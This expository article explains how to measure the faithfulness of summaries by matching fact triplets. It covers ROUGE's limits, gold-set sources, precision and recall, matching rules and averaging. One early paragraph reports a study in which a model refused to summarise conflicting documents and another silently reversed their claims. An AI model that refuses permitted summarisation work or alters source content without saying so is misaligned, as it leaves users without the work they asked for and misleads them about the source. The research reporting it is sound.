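# Measuring the factual faithfulness of abstractive summaries by matching fact triplets

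## Fact triplets, gold triplets and faithful summaries

Triplet matching automatically checks whether a summary gets its facts right. A program reduces the summary to fact triplets, which are short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Solis, based in, Lisbon). It then counts how many of them agree with the gold triplets, a second set that the evaluator treats as correct.

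Abstractive summarisation creates the need for such checks. Earlier summarisers were mostly extractive, meaning that they copied sentences or phrases from the source document and joined them together. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies of faithfulness evaluation, notes that copying preserves factual accuracy by design but often yields clumsy text. Abstractive systems, such as large language models asked for a summary, write new sentences, which read better but may not be supported by the source.

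Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, traced part of the problem to training and part to the reference summaries. Most systems of the time learned to make each word of a human-written reference summary as probable as possible, and a fluent falsehood can score nearly as well as the truth under that objective. The team used BBC articles, each paired with an introductory sentence written by its journalist, and had three annotators check every summary of 500 articles. All three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article in 76.9% of the human-written summaries, and in between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries from each of the four systems studied. Those systems and their error rates are now obsolete, but the problem with the references remains, because many triplet scores still use reference summaries as the standard.

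A more recently reported cause of unfaithful summaries is conflict between the source and what the model has learned, which has little to do with the model being weak. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. In each pair, one document's central claim agreed with what language models have learned and the other's conflicted with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 66.7% of the conflicting documents, 32.3 percentage points fewer than of the agreeing ones. On unsafe or socially sensitive material, it mostly failed by openly refusing to summarise. A 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu-3, after training on human-style preferences, instead reversed the claim without any signal in 46.9% of such cases. The paper distinguishes this behaviour from hallucination because the model alters content in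 the source rather than inventing new content. The distinction hardly matters for a triplet score, since the source supports neither a reversed claim nor an invented one.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of hallucination

Suppose an article says, "Solis, a maker of solar panels based in Lisbon, opened a factory in Porto in 2021," but the factory actually opened in 2020. The summary "Solis opened a factory in Porto in 2021" is faithful, because the source supports it, but not factual, because it is untrue. The summary "Solis opened a factory in Porto in 2020" is factual but unfaithful. Many authors, including Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, call faithfulness "factual consistency".

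Unfaithful content comes in two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, as "Solis is based in Porto" does. "Solis employs 400 people" is an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor contradicts it. This form of the typology goes back to Maynez and colleagues, whose example of an intrinsic hallucination was a summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, though the article described him as a mayoral candidate.

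Later surveys define the first category more narrowly. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) both limit it to facts that contradict the source. This can change how borderline errors are classified. Maynez and colleagues objected to "former mayor" because the article did not confirm it, which is weaker than a contradiction, so the error is arguably extrinsic under the narrower definition.

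Lamsiyah and colleagues define a faithful summary as one that doesn't add, omit or contradict information. The narrower sense, in which a summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, suits triplet scores better because they measure omission separately. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might not. They propose requiring every evaluation to state the "world" against which it judges truth. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that a comparison across hallucination benchmarks is partly a comparison of definitions.

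Researchers also disagree about whether a summary is at fault for adding true information that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues thought a summariser may draw on background knowledge if the result is accurate. Accepting true additions made little difference in their data, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions the source doesn't support) were false. It raised the best system's share of acceptable summaries only from 26.9% to 34.7%.

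### What ROUGE measures, and why one wrong name barely moves it

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed to measure how much wording a generated summary shares with reference summaries. Its basic unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. With a single reference summary,

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\text{number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference summary}}$$

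so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin defined ROUGE-N as a recall, a share of the reference, though people now commonly report an F1 score that also takes the length of the generated summary into account.

ROUGE gives a name or a date no more weight than an "in" or a "was". Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, compare "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" with "Brad Pitt was born in 1961". Five of the six words agree, so ROUGE-1 is 0.83, although the only fact in the sentence is wrong. ROUGE-2 can also miss differences in word order. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", Lin's candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the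 gunman" with it. ROUGE-L does separate those two, at 0.75 and 0.5, but it still gives the Brad Pitt sentence 0.83.

The effect is larger still over whole texts. Goodrich and colleagues took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and swapped dates, places and people for others of the same type from the same text. ROUGE-1 was still 97.08 out of 100. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to put a factual error into every sentence of a set of film summaries. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.61, while a score based on checking individual facts fell from 95.42 to 40.81.

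Both experiments changed as few words as possible, so high overlap was almost guaranteed. Errors that systems make themselves are a fairer test, but ROUGE does little better on those. Maynez and colleagues found that the rank correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was only 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.162 for ROUGE-2. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.431.

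### From a sentence to triplets

Triplets make the fact the unit of counting, where ROUGE counts words. Goodrich and colleagues define a fact as a subject that stands in some relation to an object. Their example is a sentence that gives Barack Obama's date of birth and his years as president, from which they derive (Barack Obama, president of, United States) and (Barack Obama, born on, August 4 1961), among others. The Solis sentence gives something like:

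- (Solis, makes, solar panels)
- (Solis, based in, Lisbon)
- (Solis, opened factory in, Porto)

Open extraction takes the relation from the text's own wording, so "based in" and "has its head office in" produce different triplets. Fixed-schema extraction picks the relation from a predefined list, so both phrases can become "headquarters location". However, it misses facts whose relation is not on the list.

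The list above also omits the year 2021, which does not fit neatly into a triplet. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) show the same problem in *TriQua* with a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, not counting overseas departments. A plain triplet extractor produces (France, has population of, 64.5 million), then two more triplets with the awkward subject "France's population of 64.5 million", one for the year and one for the exclusion. The first triplet lacks both the year and the exclusion, so it can match a gold triplet about a different year. Liu et al. instead attach such details to the triplet as qualifiers.

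### Four sources of gold triplets

A triplet can only be scored as right or wrong against a gold set, and gold sets come from four sources. Suppose a generated summary contains the triplet (Solis, founded in, 2009), which is true. The article doesn't mention the year, but the reference summary does, because the journalist who wrote it happened to know it. The triplet is then scored as right if the gold set comes from the reference summary, but wrong if it comes from the article.

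| Gold triplets from | Question the score answers | (Solis, founded in, 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Does the summary agree with the facts that annotators marked? | Depends on their instructions |
| A knowledge base, such as Wikidata | Are the summary's statements true, as far as the knowledge base goes? | Match, if the base covers Solis |
| The reference summary | Does the summary contain the same facts as one that a person wrote? | Match |
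| The source document | Does the source support the summary? | No match |

Only the last row addresses faithfulness directly. Human annotation can too, if annotators work from the source document and mark everything in it that a summary might use. If they mark only what they think is important, a minor detail in the summary will count as an error even when the source supports it.

Comparing a summary with a knowledge base helps assess its factuality, but it penalises a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the article. Knowledge bases also have gaps, so a missing entry does not show that a statement is false.

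Comparing a summary with gold triplets from a reference summary tests both its accuracy and its choice of what to include. A summariser loses points for choosing different facts from the reference, even if they are all in the article, and gains points for inventing the same detail as the journalist who wrote the reference. How often references disagree with their sources has to be measured, and this matters more for hospital discharge summaries.

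Even specialists mistake one kind of gold set for another. Goodrich and colleagues defined their score as a comparison between the generated summary and the reference summary. Huang and colleagues present it under metrics that compare a summary with its source document, and *MQAG* (2023) explicitly describes it as a comparison of triplets from the source and the summary. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the two comparisons measure different things, and a reader who knows the score only from the later descriptions would wrongly take it for a test of faithfulness.

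### Precision, recall and F1

Let $S$ be the set of triplets from one generated summary and $G$ the gold set. The triplets in both sets, $S \cap G$, are the matches. Then

$$P=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|},\qquad R=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|S\cap G|}{|S|+|G|}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the summary's triplets that match, and recall $R$ is the share of the gold triplets that the summary covers. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are. (The same ratios also serve to grade triplet extractors, as in the benchmark *Text2KGBench* (2023), so a paper may report two quite different F1 scores, one for its extractor and one for its summaries.)

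When the gold triplets come from the source document, low precision suggests that the summary contains unsupported content, but low recall mostly reflects that the summary is short. For example, if an article has 100 triplets and a faithful summary has five of them, precision is 1 and recall is 0.05. When the gold triplets come from a reference summary, low recall is a more useful sign of omission, because a person has already decided what was worth keeping. Low precision, however, may only mean that the system chose different facts from the source.

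Precision alone is easy to inflate because a short text can score too highly by making few claims, as Liu, Thoma and Rettinger point out. Recall corrects for this, but it requires deciding which facts a good summary should contain. They consider that choice so subjective that they leave recall out of their own score. A refusal, like those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, is the extreme case because it contains no triplets, so recall is zero and precision is undefined.

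F1 doesn't show whether a summary omits facts or adds unsupported ones. A summary with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45 has an F1 of 0.6 and leaves out more than half of what it should contain. Swapping the two values gives the same F1, but then more than half of the summary is unsupported. The formulas also don't distinguish between the two kinds of hallucination. "Solis is based in Porto" and "Solis employs 400 people" each add one unmatched triplet to $S$. The first may lower the scores more, because the wrong city often replaces the right one, which leaves the gold triplet (Solis, based in, Lisbon) unmatched as well.

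Every metric in this family has three steps: extraction, matching and aggregation. Extraction turns the texts into triplets, and its mistakes affect the score. If the extractor misses a fact in the source, a faithful sentence about that fact looks like a hallucination. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, list incomplete and inaccurate extraction among the main weaknesses of the approach. Matching decides which triplets count as the same. The set formulas above require all three components to be identical, while other metrics give partial credit for close matches. Aggregation combines the matches into one figure for a whole collection of summaries, either by averaging the scores of the individual summaries or by adding up all the counts first. The second method, called micro-averaging, gives long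 summaries more influence.

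## A worked example: exact and partial matches in two summaries

Two invented summaries are enough to show how much a triplet score depends on the rules for matching and averaging. Summary A has four gold triplets:

- (Ana Ruiz, founded, Solis)
- (Solis, based in, Lisbon)
- (Solis, acquired, Norvent)
- (Norvent, employs, 200 people)

The extractor finds three triplets in the summary itself:

- (Ana Ruiz, founded, Solis)
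- (Solis, based in, Madrid)
- (Norvent, acquired, Solis)

Summary A has the right founder but the wrong city, reverses who took over whom, and omits the number of employees. Summary B is longer and better. It has six gold triplets and seven generated ones. Six of the generated triplets match exactly, and the seventh is extra.

### Four rules for Summary A

Under exact match, only the founder triplet counts, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.29. Partial-credit rules replace the number of matches in the formulas with a sum of credits, $T$, so $F_1=2T/(|S|+|G|)$.

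The table compares exact match with three such rules.

| Rule | Founder | City | Takeover | Total credit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Half credit for two shared components | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| A third per component in the same position | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.57 |
| A third per component in any position | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.76 |

The highest score is the hardest to defend because it ignores position. (Norvent, acquired, Solis) is then the same triplet as (Solis, acquired, Norvent), and the reversed takeover counts as fully correct. That would be fine for a symmetric relation such as "sibling", which holds in both directions. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) created artificial errors by swapping subjects and objects. They left out symmetric relations and labelled every other swap as incorrect.

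XQDT is a metric for checking a text against a set of triplets. A fine-tuned language model labels each triplet as correct, incorrect or omitted, and lists any extra ones that it finds in the text. Then

$$P=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{extra}+\text{incorrect}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{omitted}+\text{incorrect}}$$

Summary A has one correct triplet, two incorrect ones (the city and the takeover), one omitted and none extra, so precision is 1/3 and recall 1/4, the same as under exact match. Unlike the two ratios, the labels show that most of A's errors are distortions rather than omissions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may be more lenient when only part of a triplet is wrong, so their scores and human scores may differ in absolute scale.

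All three partial rules give the wrong city enough credit that naming it scores higher than naming no city. If Summary A had left out where Solis is based, its exact-match F1 would rise from 0.29 to 0.33, because it would have one fewer error. Under the rule that gives a third for each component matched in the same position, its F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.44. In general, adding a triplet with credit $c$ raises F1 whenever $c$ is more than half the current F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, a credit of two thirds is always enough. Under this rule, including a false statement that shares two components with an otherwise unmatched gold triplet therefore always scores higher than leaving it out.

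Why give partial credit at all? Negi, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Temporal Knowledge-Base Creation for Fine-Grained Opinion Analysis with Language Models*, object that exact match makes a whole extraction worthless because of one slip. They were grading language models that extract opinions from text, where a record may include the holder of the opinion, its target, the sentiment and the reason. Their credit for a pair of records is the share of the gold record's components that the extracted record also has:

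$$f(s,g)=\frac{|s\cap g|}{|g|}$$

Each matching component of a triplet counts for a third. If each component is labeled, as in "subject: Norvent", the reversed takeover gets 1/3, but bare values would give it full credit because their positions would be ignored.

Their objection is a good one for extractors. If a program finds the right company and relation but the wrong city, two of the three parts are correct, and a developer will want to know that. The objection is much weaker for summaries, because a reader who is told that Solis is based in Madrid is misinformed. Some metrics built for summaries, including that of Goodrich and colleagues, instead treat the right subject and relation with a different object as evidence of an error.

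Published names for these rules can mislead. Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, describe a competition in which systems turned triplets into text and text into triplets. For the second task, the scorer first tidies up the wording, for example by lower-casing it and removing quotation marks. It then pairs the triplets and judges them component by component at four levels:

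- **Strict:** the components must be identical and in the same position.
- **Exact:** they must be identical, but position is irrelevant.
- **Partial:** they must overlap at least partly, and position is irrelevant.
- **Type:** they must overlap at least partly and be in the same position.

By this description, Summary A has an F1 of 0.57 at the Strict level and 0.76 at the Exact level, which accepts the reversed takeover. Neither is exact match in the usual sense, which requires the whole triplet to be right. ("Partial" is no more stable a name, since RadGraph F1, a score for radiology reports, uses it for a different comparison again.)

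Which system came first depended on the level. On English text, a system from Amazon's Shanghai laboratory led Google's bt5 by 0.686 to 0.675 at the Strict level, but bt5 led by 0.737 to 0.700 at the Type level. Apparently bt5 produced more components that were close but not identical to the gold wording.

### One-to-one alignment

A partial-credit rule needs to know which gold triplet each generated one should be compared with. The usual answer is a one-to-one alignment, where no triplet on either side has more than one partner. These are the possible credits for Summary A, with a third per component in the same position:

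| Generated | Gold: Ruiz founded Solis | Gold: Solis based in Lisbon | Gold: Solis acquired Norvent | Gold: Norvent employs 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz founded Solis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solis based in Madrid | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Norvent acquired Solis | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Choosing the best pairing is an assignment problem, like giving workers one job each so that the total output is as large as possible. Let $c_{ij}$ be the credit for generated triplet $i$ and gold triplet $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the two are partners and 0 otherwise. The task is to find

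$$\max_x \sum_{i,j}c_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_i x_{ij}\le 1$$

There are only 24 complete pairings of three generated triplets with four gold triplets, so a person can check them by hand. With thirty of each, there are more than 10³². The Hungarian algorithm, which Efimov-Zhang and colleagues use for one of their scores, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

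Two different pairings give Summary A its best total of 2. The reversed takeover can get its third of a point from the gold takeover, which has the same relation, or from the triplet about employees, which has the same subject, Norvent. Though the score is the same, an error report based on the alignment would list a garbled takeover under the first pairing and a garbled number of employees under the second.

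Some scorers use a simpler greedy method, which repeatedly takes the best remaining pair and removes both triplets. This can miss the best total. Suppose the gold triplets are (Solis, based in, Lisbon) and (Solis, acquired, Norvent), and the summary contains (Solis, based in, Madrid) and (Norvent, based in, Lisbon). Both generated triplets share two components with the first gold triplet. If the greedy method pairs the Madrid triplet with it, the remaining two triplets have no matching components, and the total is 2/3. The best assignment pairs the Norvent triplet with the first gold triplet and "Solis based in Madrid" with "Solis acquired Norvent", for a total of 1. This assignment gives the summary the most credit the rule allows, even though the second pair isn't a sensible comparison.

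Without a one-to-one limit, several generated triplets can get credit for matching the same gold triplet. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Code-Switching for Cross-lingual Aspect Sentiment Triplet Extraction*, score triplets of a reviewed feature, an opinion about it and a sentiment. To calculate precision, they match each generated triplet to the most similar gold triplet, even if another generated triplet has already been matched to it. Suppose a summary makes only three claims, placing Solis in Madrid, in Porto and in Paris. Under the same matching rule, with a third of a point per component, each claim would score 2/3 against the gold triplet about Lisbon, and precision would be 0.67. A one-to-one alignment with A's gold set would give 0.33, although none of the claims is correct.

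Limiting triplets to one-to-one matches also has a drawback, so *CaRB* (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019), a benchmark for open extraction, applies the limit to precision but not to recall. Its example is the sentence "I ate an apple and an orange", with one gold triplet for each fruit. A system may pack both into a single triplet, (I, ate, an apple and an orange). One-to-one matching would treat the orange as missing, although the system did extract it. If both gold triplets can match that extraction, recall rises to 1, while the excess words still lower precision to 0.57.

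The drawback is that, in the same example, a system that extracts only (I, ate, an apple) still has a recall of 0.87. It gets full credit for the triplet about the apple and three quarters for (I, ate, an orange), because three of the four words in the second triplet also occur in the first. Scoring a summary this way would hide an omission. *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* (2022) reports results under both CaRB's original rule and a one-to-one variant, which shows how the choice of rule affects the scores.

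### Overlap between words

The exact matching used so far is too crude when the wording varies, since "Solis" and "Solis Ltd" may be the same company. CaRB therefore compares the words within each component. If the generated and gold relations share at least one word, it matches the words of the generated relation, subject and object with those of their gold counterparts. The precision of a pair is the share of generated words that match, and its recall is the share of gold words that match.

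CaRB improved on the older benchmark OIE2016 by keeping the components of a triplet separate. OIE2016 joined each triplet into a string of words, so the scrambled (ate, an apple, I) got full marks against (I, ate, an apple), where CaRB gives it zero. The benchmarks also ranked two extractors, PropS and ClausIE, in opposite orders. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked trained crowdworkers to compare the extractors' output on 100 sentences. They preferred ClausIE on 69 and PropS on 15, which matches CaRB's ranking.

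But word overlap also brings back the weakness of ROUGE on a smaller scale, because a wrong object lowers the score less when the correct relation is longer. "Solis based in Madrid" shares three of its four words with the gold triplet, so it now scores 0.75 despite the wrong city, more than the two thirds it got when components counted equally. If both texts had used the relation "has its registered head office in", it would score 0.88.

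One remedy is the scorer of *WiRe57* (2018), another benchmark for open extraction, which lets two triplets match only if they share at least one word in the subject, one in the relation and one in the object. Madrid and Lisbon share no words, so the triplet with the wrong city scores zero, as does the reversed takeover. Summary A's F1 drops to 0.31, compared with 0.60 under CaRB's rules. But the rule can miss errors in objects with more than one word. (Norvent, employs, 400 people) would still match on the word "people" and score 0.75 despite the wrong number. *OpenIE6* (2020) compares several of these scorers on the same gold triplets and notes that any remaining difference in results comes from the design of the scorer.

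*BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021) rejects word overlap altogether. It gives the example of a CaRB sentence about a senator who is confident of having enough votes to block a measure "with procedural actions". CaRB's only gold triplet for this sentence is long, with everything from "sufficient votes" onwards as the object. An extraction with "sufficient votes" as the object gets perfect precision and a recall of 0.50. One with "sufficient procedural actions" also gets perfect precision, and a recall of 0.56. The second extraction scores higher even though it is wrong, since the senator has votes, not actions.

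They also built a deliberately bad extractor that makes every verb a relation, with all the preceding text as the subject and all the following text as the object. Its recall on CaRB was 0.70, higher than any of the six real extractors they tested, because very long triplets contain most of the gold words. On BenchIE its recall was 0.02.

BenchIE gets this result with exact match and handles variation in wording by listing every acceptable version of each fact. It lists 46 for the sentence about the senator. A generated triplet is correct only if it is identical to one on the list, and a system earns credit for each fact only once, however many versions it produces. Across the six real extractors and the bad one, CaRB's F1 scores were on average 26 percentage points higher than BenchIE's. The rankings also differed. The extractor M²OIE came first on CaRB with 0.61 but scored only 0.23 on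 BenchIE, where two older rule-based systems tied for first with 0.34.

For Summary A, such a list would accept (Solis, has its head office in, Lisbon) and reject Madrid, as an evaluator would want, but compiling one takes a lot of labour. Two experts spent 80 hours each on 300 English sentences, about 16 minutes per sentence, and wrote down 136,357 versions of 1,350 facts. Lamarche and Langlais (2024) still found errors, omissions and problems with the matching, so in *BenchIE^FL* they kept the principles but annotated the benchmark again by hand. Few teams could prepare gold triplets for hundreds of news articles in this way.

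### Similarity of meaning

Embeddings can recognise different wordings of the same fact with less computation. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is usually higher when the texts are closer in meaning. A scorer can count every pair above a threshold, such as 0.9, as a match, or use the similarity as the credit.

Neither solves the problem of the wrong city. "Solis based in Madrid" and "Solis based in Lisbon" differ by one word, and both cities are Iberian capitals, so an embedding model may well put them close together. If that pair has a similarity of 0.92, and the Lisbon triplet and a correct paraphrase of it have a similarity of 0.88, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the error. Using the similarity as credit avoids a threshold but gives nearly every pair some credit.

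XQDT shows how large the effect of such choices can be. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could find triplets that a text expresses but the accompanying data lack. They compared the models' answers with the gold errors in three ways. Triple-level scoring is exact match. Element-level scoring counts how many of the three components are identical in each matched pair. Similarity-based scoring adds up the cosine similarities in the best one-to-one alignment, with no threshold. The same output from GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, had these F1 scores (in %):

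| Type of error | Triple-level | Element-level | Similarity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra | 18.0 | 45.1 | 72.8 |
| Omitted | 81.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Incorrect | 78.1 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

The matching rules give widely different results only for extra content. A model can copy an omitted or incorrect triplet from its input data, so the wording will be right if it picks the right triplet. For extra content, it has to write its own triplets, which it can word in many ways. The choice of matching rule therefore matters more when the wording is freer, which is a problem for open extraction from abstractive summaries.

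Training on the expected wording removes much of the gap. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 scored 81.3, 89.3 and 94.0 on extra content. The smallest Qwen3 model, trained only on the WebNLG data and tested on restaurant descriptions, scored 68.3 by similarity but 2.8 by exact match. It probably found much of the extra content but named the relations as WebNLG does, so 2.8 understates what it found. It is harder to say how far 68.3 overstates it, because similar triplets can still state different facts.

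### Micro and macro averages

For a test set of summaries $d$, the micro-averaged scores are

$$P_{\text{micro}}=\frac{\sum_d T_d}{\sum_d |S_d|},\qquad R_{\text{micro}}=\frac{\sum_d T_d}{\sum_d |G_d|},\qquad F_{1,\text{micro}}=\frac{2\sum_d T_d}{\sum_d |S_d|+\sum_d |G_d|}$$

With exact match, Summary A contributes one match, three generated triplets and four gold ones, and Summary B contributes six, seven and six. That makes seven matches out of ten generated and ten gold triplets, so micro precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. The macro F1 is the mean of the two summaries' own scores, 0.29 and 0.92, which is 0.60. (Averaging precision and recall first and computing F1 from those gives 0.61, so a paper should say which it did.)

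| Rule | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Half credit for two shared components | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| A third per component in the same position | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A third per component in any position | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Only Summary A's credit changes from row to row. B's six gold triplets already have perfect partners, which leaves none for the extra one.

The micro F1 score is a mean of the individual F1 scores, weighted by each summary's total number of generated and gold triplets. A has seven and B has thirteen, so their weights are 35% and 65%. If B were ten times as long and just as accurate, micro F1 would rise to 0.89 while macro F1 stayed at 0.60. A would be no better, and someone who picked one of the two summaries at random would still have an even chance of getting the bad one.

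Which average is better depends on the question. Micro precision estimates how often a statement drawn at random from the whole collection is right. Macro precision describes the typical summary, but it is sensitive to very short ones, since a summary with one generated and one gold triplet can only score 0 or 1 under exact match. Reporting both takes little extra work, and a large gap between them suggests that accuracy varies with summary length.

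"Macro" can also refer to something else. Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, trained extractors called SynthIE to find Wikidata triplets in text. Their micro formulas are the ones above, with exact matches as the credits. Their macro scores average over relations, such as "place of birth", and not over documents. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of relations, and $S_d^{(r)}$ and $G_d^{(r)}$ contain only the triplets with relation $r$, then

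$$P_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{\sum_d |S_d^{(r)}\cap G_d^{(r)}|}{\sum_d |S_d^{(r)}|}$$

and recall has $|G_d^{(r)}|$ in the denominator instead. This guards against an extractor that does well only on common relations. On one test set the older extractor GenIE had a micro F1 of 34.6 and a macro F1 of 13.9. Its score was close to zero for the 46% of relations with fewer than 32 training examples. SynthIE, whose training data covered the relations more evenly, had 91.4 and 93.1. The method suits fixed-schema extraction. With open extraction, many relations would occur only once, and each would count as much as a common one.

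### Empty sets and confidence intervals

Suppose the model refuses to write a third summary, C, which has five gold triplets. If the evaluator drops C because its precision is undefined, micro F1 stays at 0.70 and macro F1 at 0.60, so the refusal is not penalized. If the evaluator keeps C, micro precision is still 0.70, but micro recall falls to 0.47 and micro F1 to 0.56. Macro F1 falls to 0.40 when C is scored as zero.

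The case where both sets are empty matters less for summaries than for error detection, where the right answer is often "no errors". Such cases add nothing to a micro score, but a macro score needs a rule for them. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues assign a score of 1 if the model correctly reports no errors, and 0 if it reports errors that don't exist. This is reasonable, but empty cases can dominate the score when they are common. Sheng and colleagues, who also count two empty answers as an exact match, had a Norwegian test set in which 47% of the examples contained nothing to extract. A dummy system that always returned an empty list scored 38.5, higher than the best real system (37.7) and GPT-4 (34.1). An evaluator can detect this problem by scoring an all-empty system and by reporting results on the non-empty examples separately.

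A score also needs a margin of error, which evaluators often estimate with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the score, repeat both steps many times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

The items drawn should be whole summaries, because errors within a summary tend to occur together. A model that confuses Solis with Norvent will probably get every triplet about either company wrong. In an extreme case, 50 summaries have ten generated triplets each, and half of the summaries are entirely right and half entirely wrong, so precision is 0.50. Treating the 500 triplets as independent gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, but drawing whole summaries gives about 14. The larger margin is correct because there were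 only 50 independent outcomes. The difference can also be small. For 100 summaries, half like A and half like B, the margins for precision are 4.0 and 4.3 points. Drawing whole summaries also keeps each generated triplet with its gold set, which recall and F1 require.

With A and B alone, a draw contains A twice, B twice or one of each, so the exact micro F1 is 0.29, 0.92 or 0.70, respectively. Two summaries are too few to judge a system. The margin shrinks as the test set grows. In Josifoski and colleagues' results, GenIE's micro F1 had a margin of 3.0 points on 360 hand-annotated texts and 0.2 on about 46,000 synthetic ones.

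To compare two systems, it is better to draw the same summaries for both and compute the difference in scores each time, because a difficult article tends to lower both scores. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues did this for two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on different data. On a test of recognising descriptions without errors, the difference was 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.7, which excludes zero. The difference on a test of detecting added content was larger, at 2.9 points, but could easily be due to chance because its interval ran from −4.2 to 9.6.

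## Google's 2019 fact-accuracy metric with a fixed list of relations

Scoring summaries by three-part units is older than neural summarisation. In *Automated Summarization Evaluation with Basic Elements*, Hovy, Lin and colleagues (2006) parsed each sentence and cut the parse tree into small pieces. A piece was either a single head word, such as a noun, or a head word with one dependent word and the relation between them. For example, "sanction against Libya" gave (sanction, Libya, against). Each piece earned one point for every reference summary that contained it. The team listed several ways to match pieces, including by synonym and paraphrase, but implemented only the matching of identical words. They tested the method on a 2005 competition in which 32 systems answered questions from sets of 25 to 50 texts, and reported that its scores correlated highly with human ratings of the answers.

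Basic Elements measure how much of the expected content a summary covers, and each piece, such as (sanction, Libya, against), is too small to be judged true or false. The pieces also depended heavily on the parser, since the lists from different parsers had only about 40% in common.

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, came closer to checking facts. Their systems wrote reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Each table entry has an entity, a value and a type, such as (Russell Westbrook, 50, points). To score a report, a program pairs the names and numbers in each sentence and predicts which statistic, if any, links them. The program was over 90% accurate on held-out data and found about 60% of the relations the tables supported.

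Let $S$ be the records extracted from a generated report, $D$ the records in the table and $H$ the records extracted from a human-written report of the same game. In the notation of this section, the formulas in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) for the two main scores are

$$\text{relation generation precision}=\frac{|S\cap D|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{content selection precision}=\frac{|S\cap H|}{|S|},\qquad \text{content selection recall}=\frac{|S\cap H|}{|H|}$$

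Relation generation measures whether the facts in the report are correct, and content selection measures whether the report covers what a person would have covered. A simple program that filled in sentence templates shows why they need separate scores. Its relation generation precision was 99%, but its content selection precision was only 18%, because it included far more statistics than a journalist would. The neural systems had relation generation precision between 47% and 71%.

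Wiseman and colleagues also asked people to count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. For the system with the best automatic precision, the average counts imply that 67% of facts were supported, compared with an automatic score of 69% for the same kind of output. For the weakest system, the figures were 42% and 48%. They differed more for the human-written reports, at 74% and 92%, so either the raters or the extractor made many mistakes on those reports.

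### Gold triplets from Wikipedia introductions

A basketball summary can be checked against a table of 628 records, and a statistic that contradicts the table is almost certainly wrong. Ordinary text has no such table, so Goodrich and colleagues, then at Google Brain, extracted the gold triplets from a reference summary. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) credits them with the first reference-based estimate of factuality for generated summaries.

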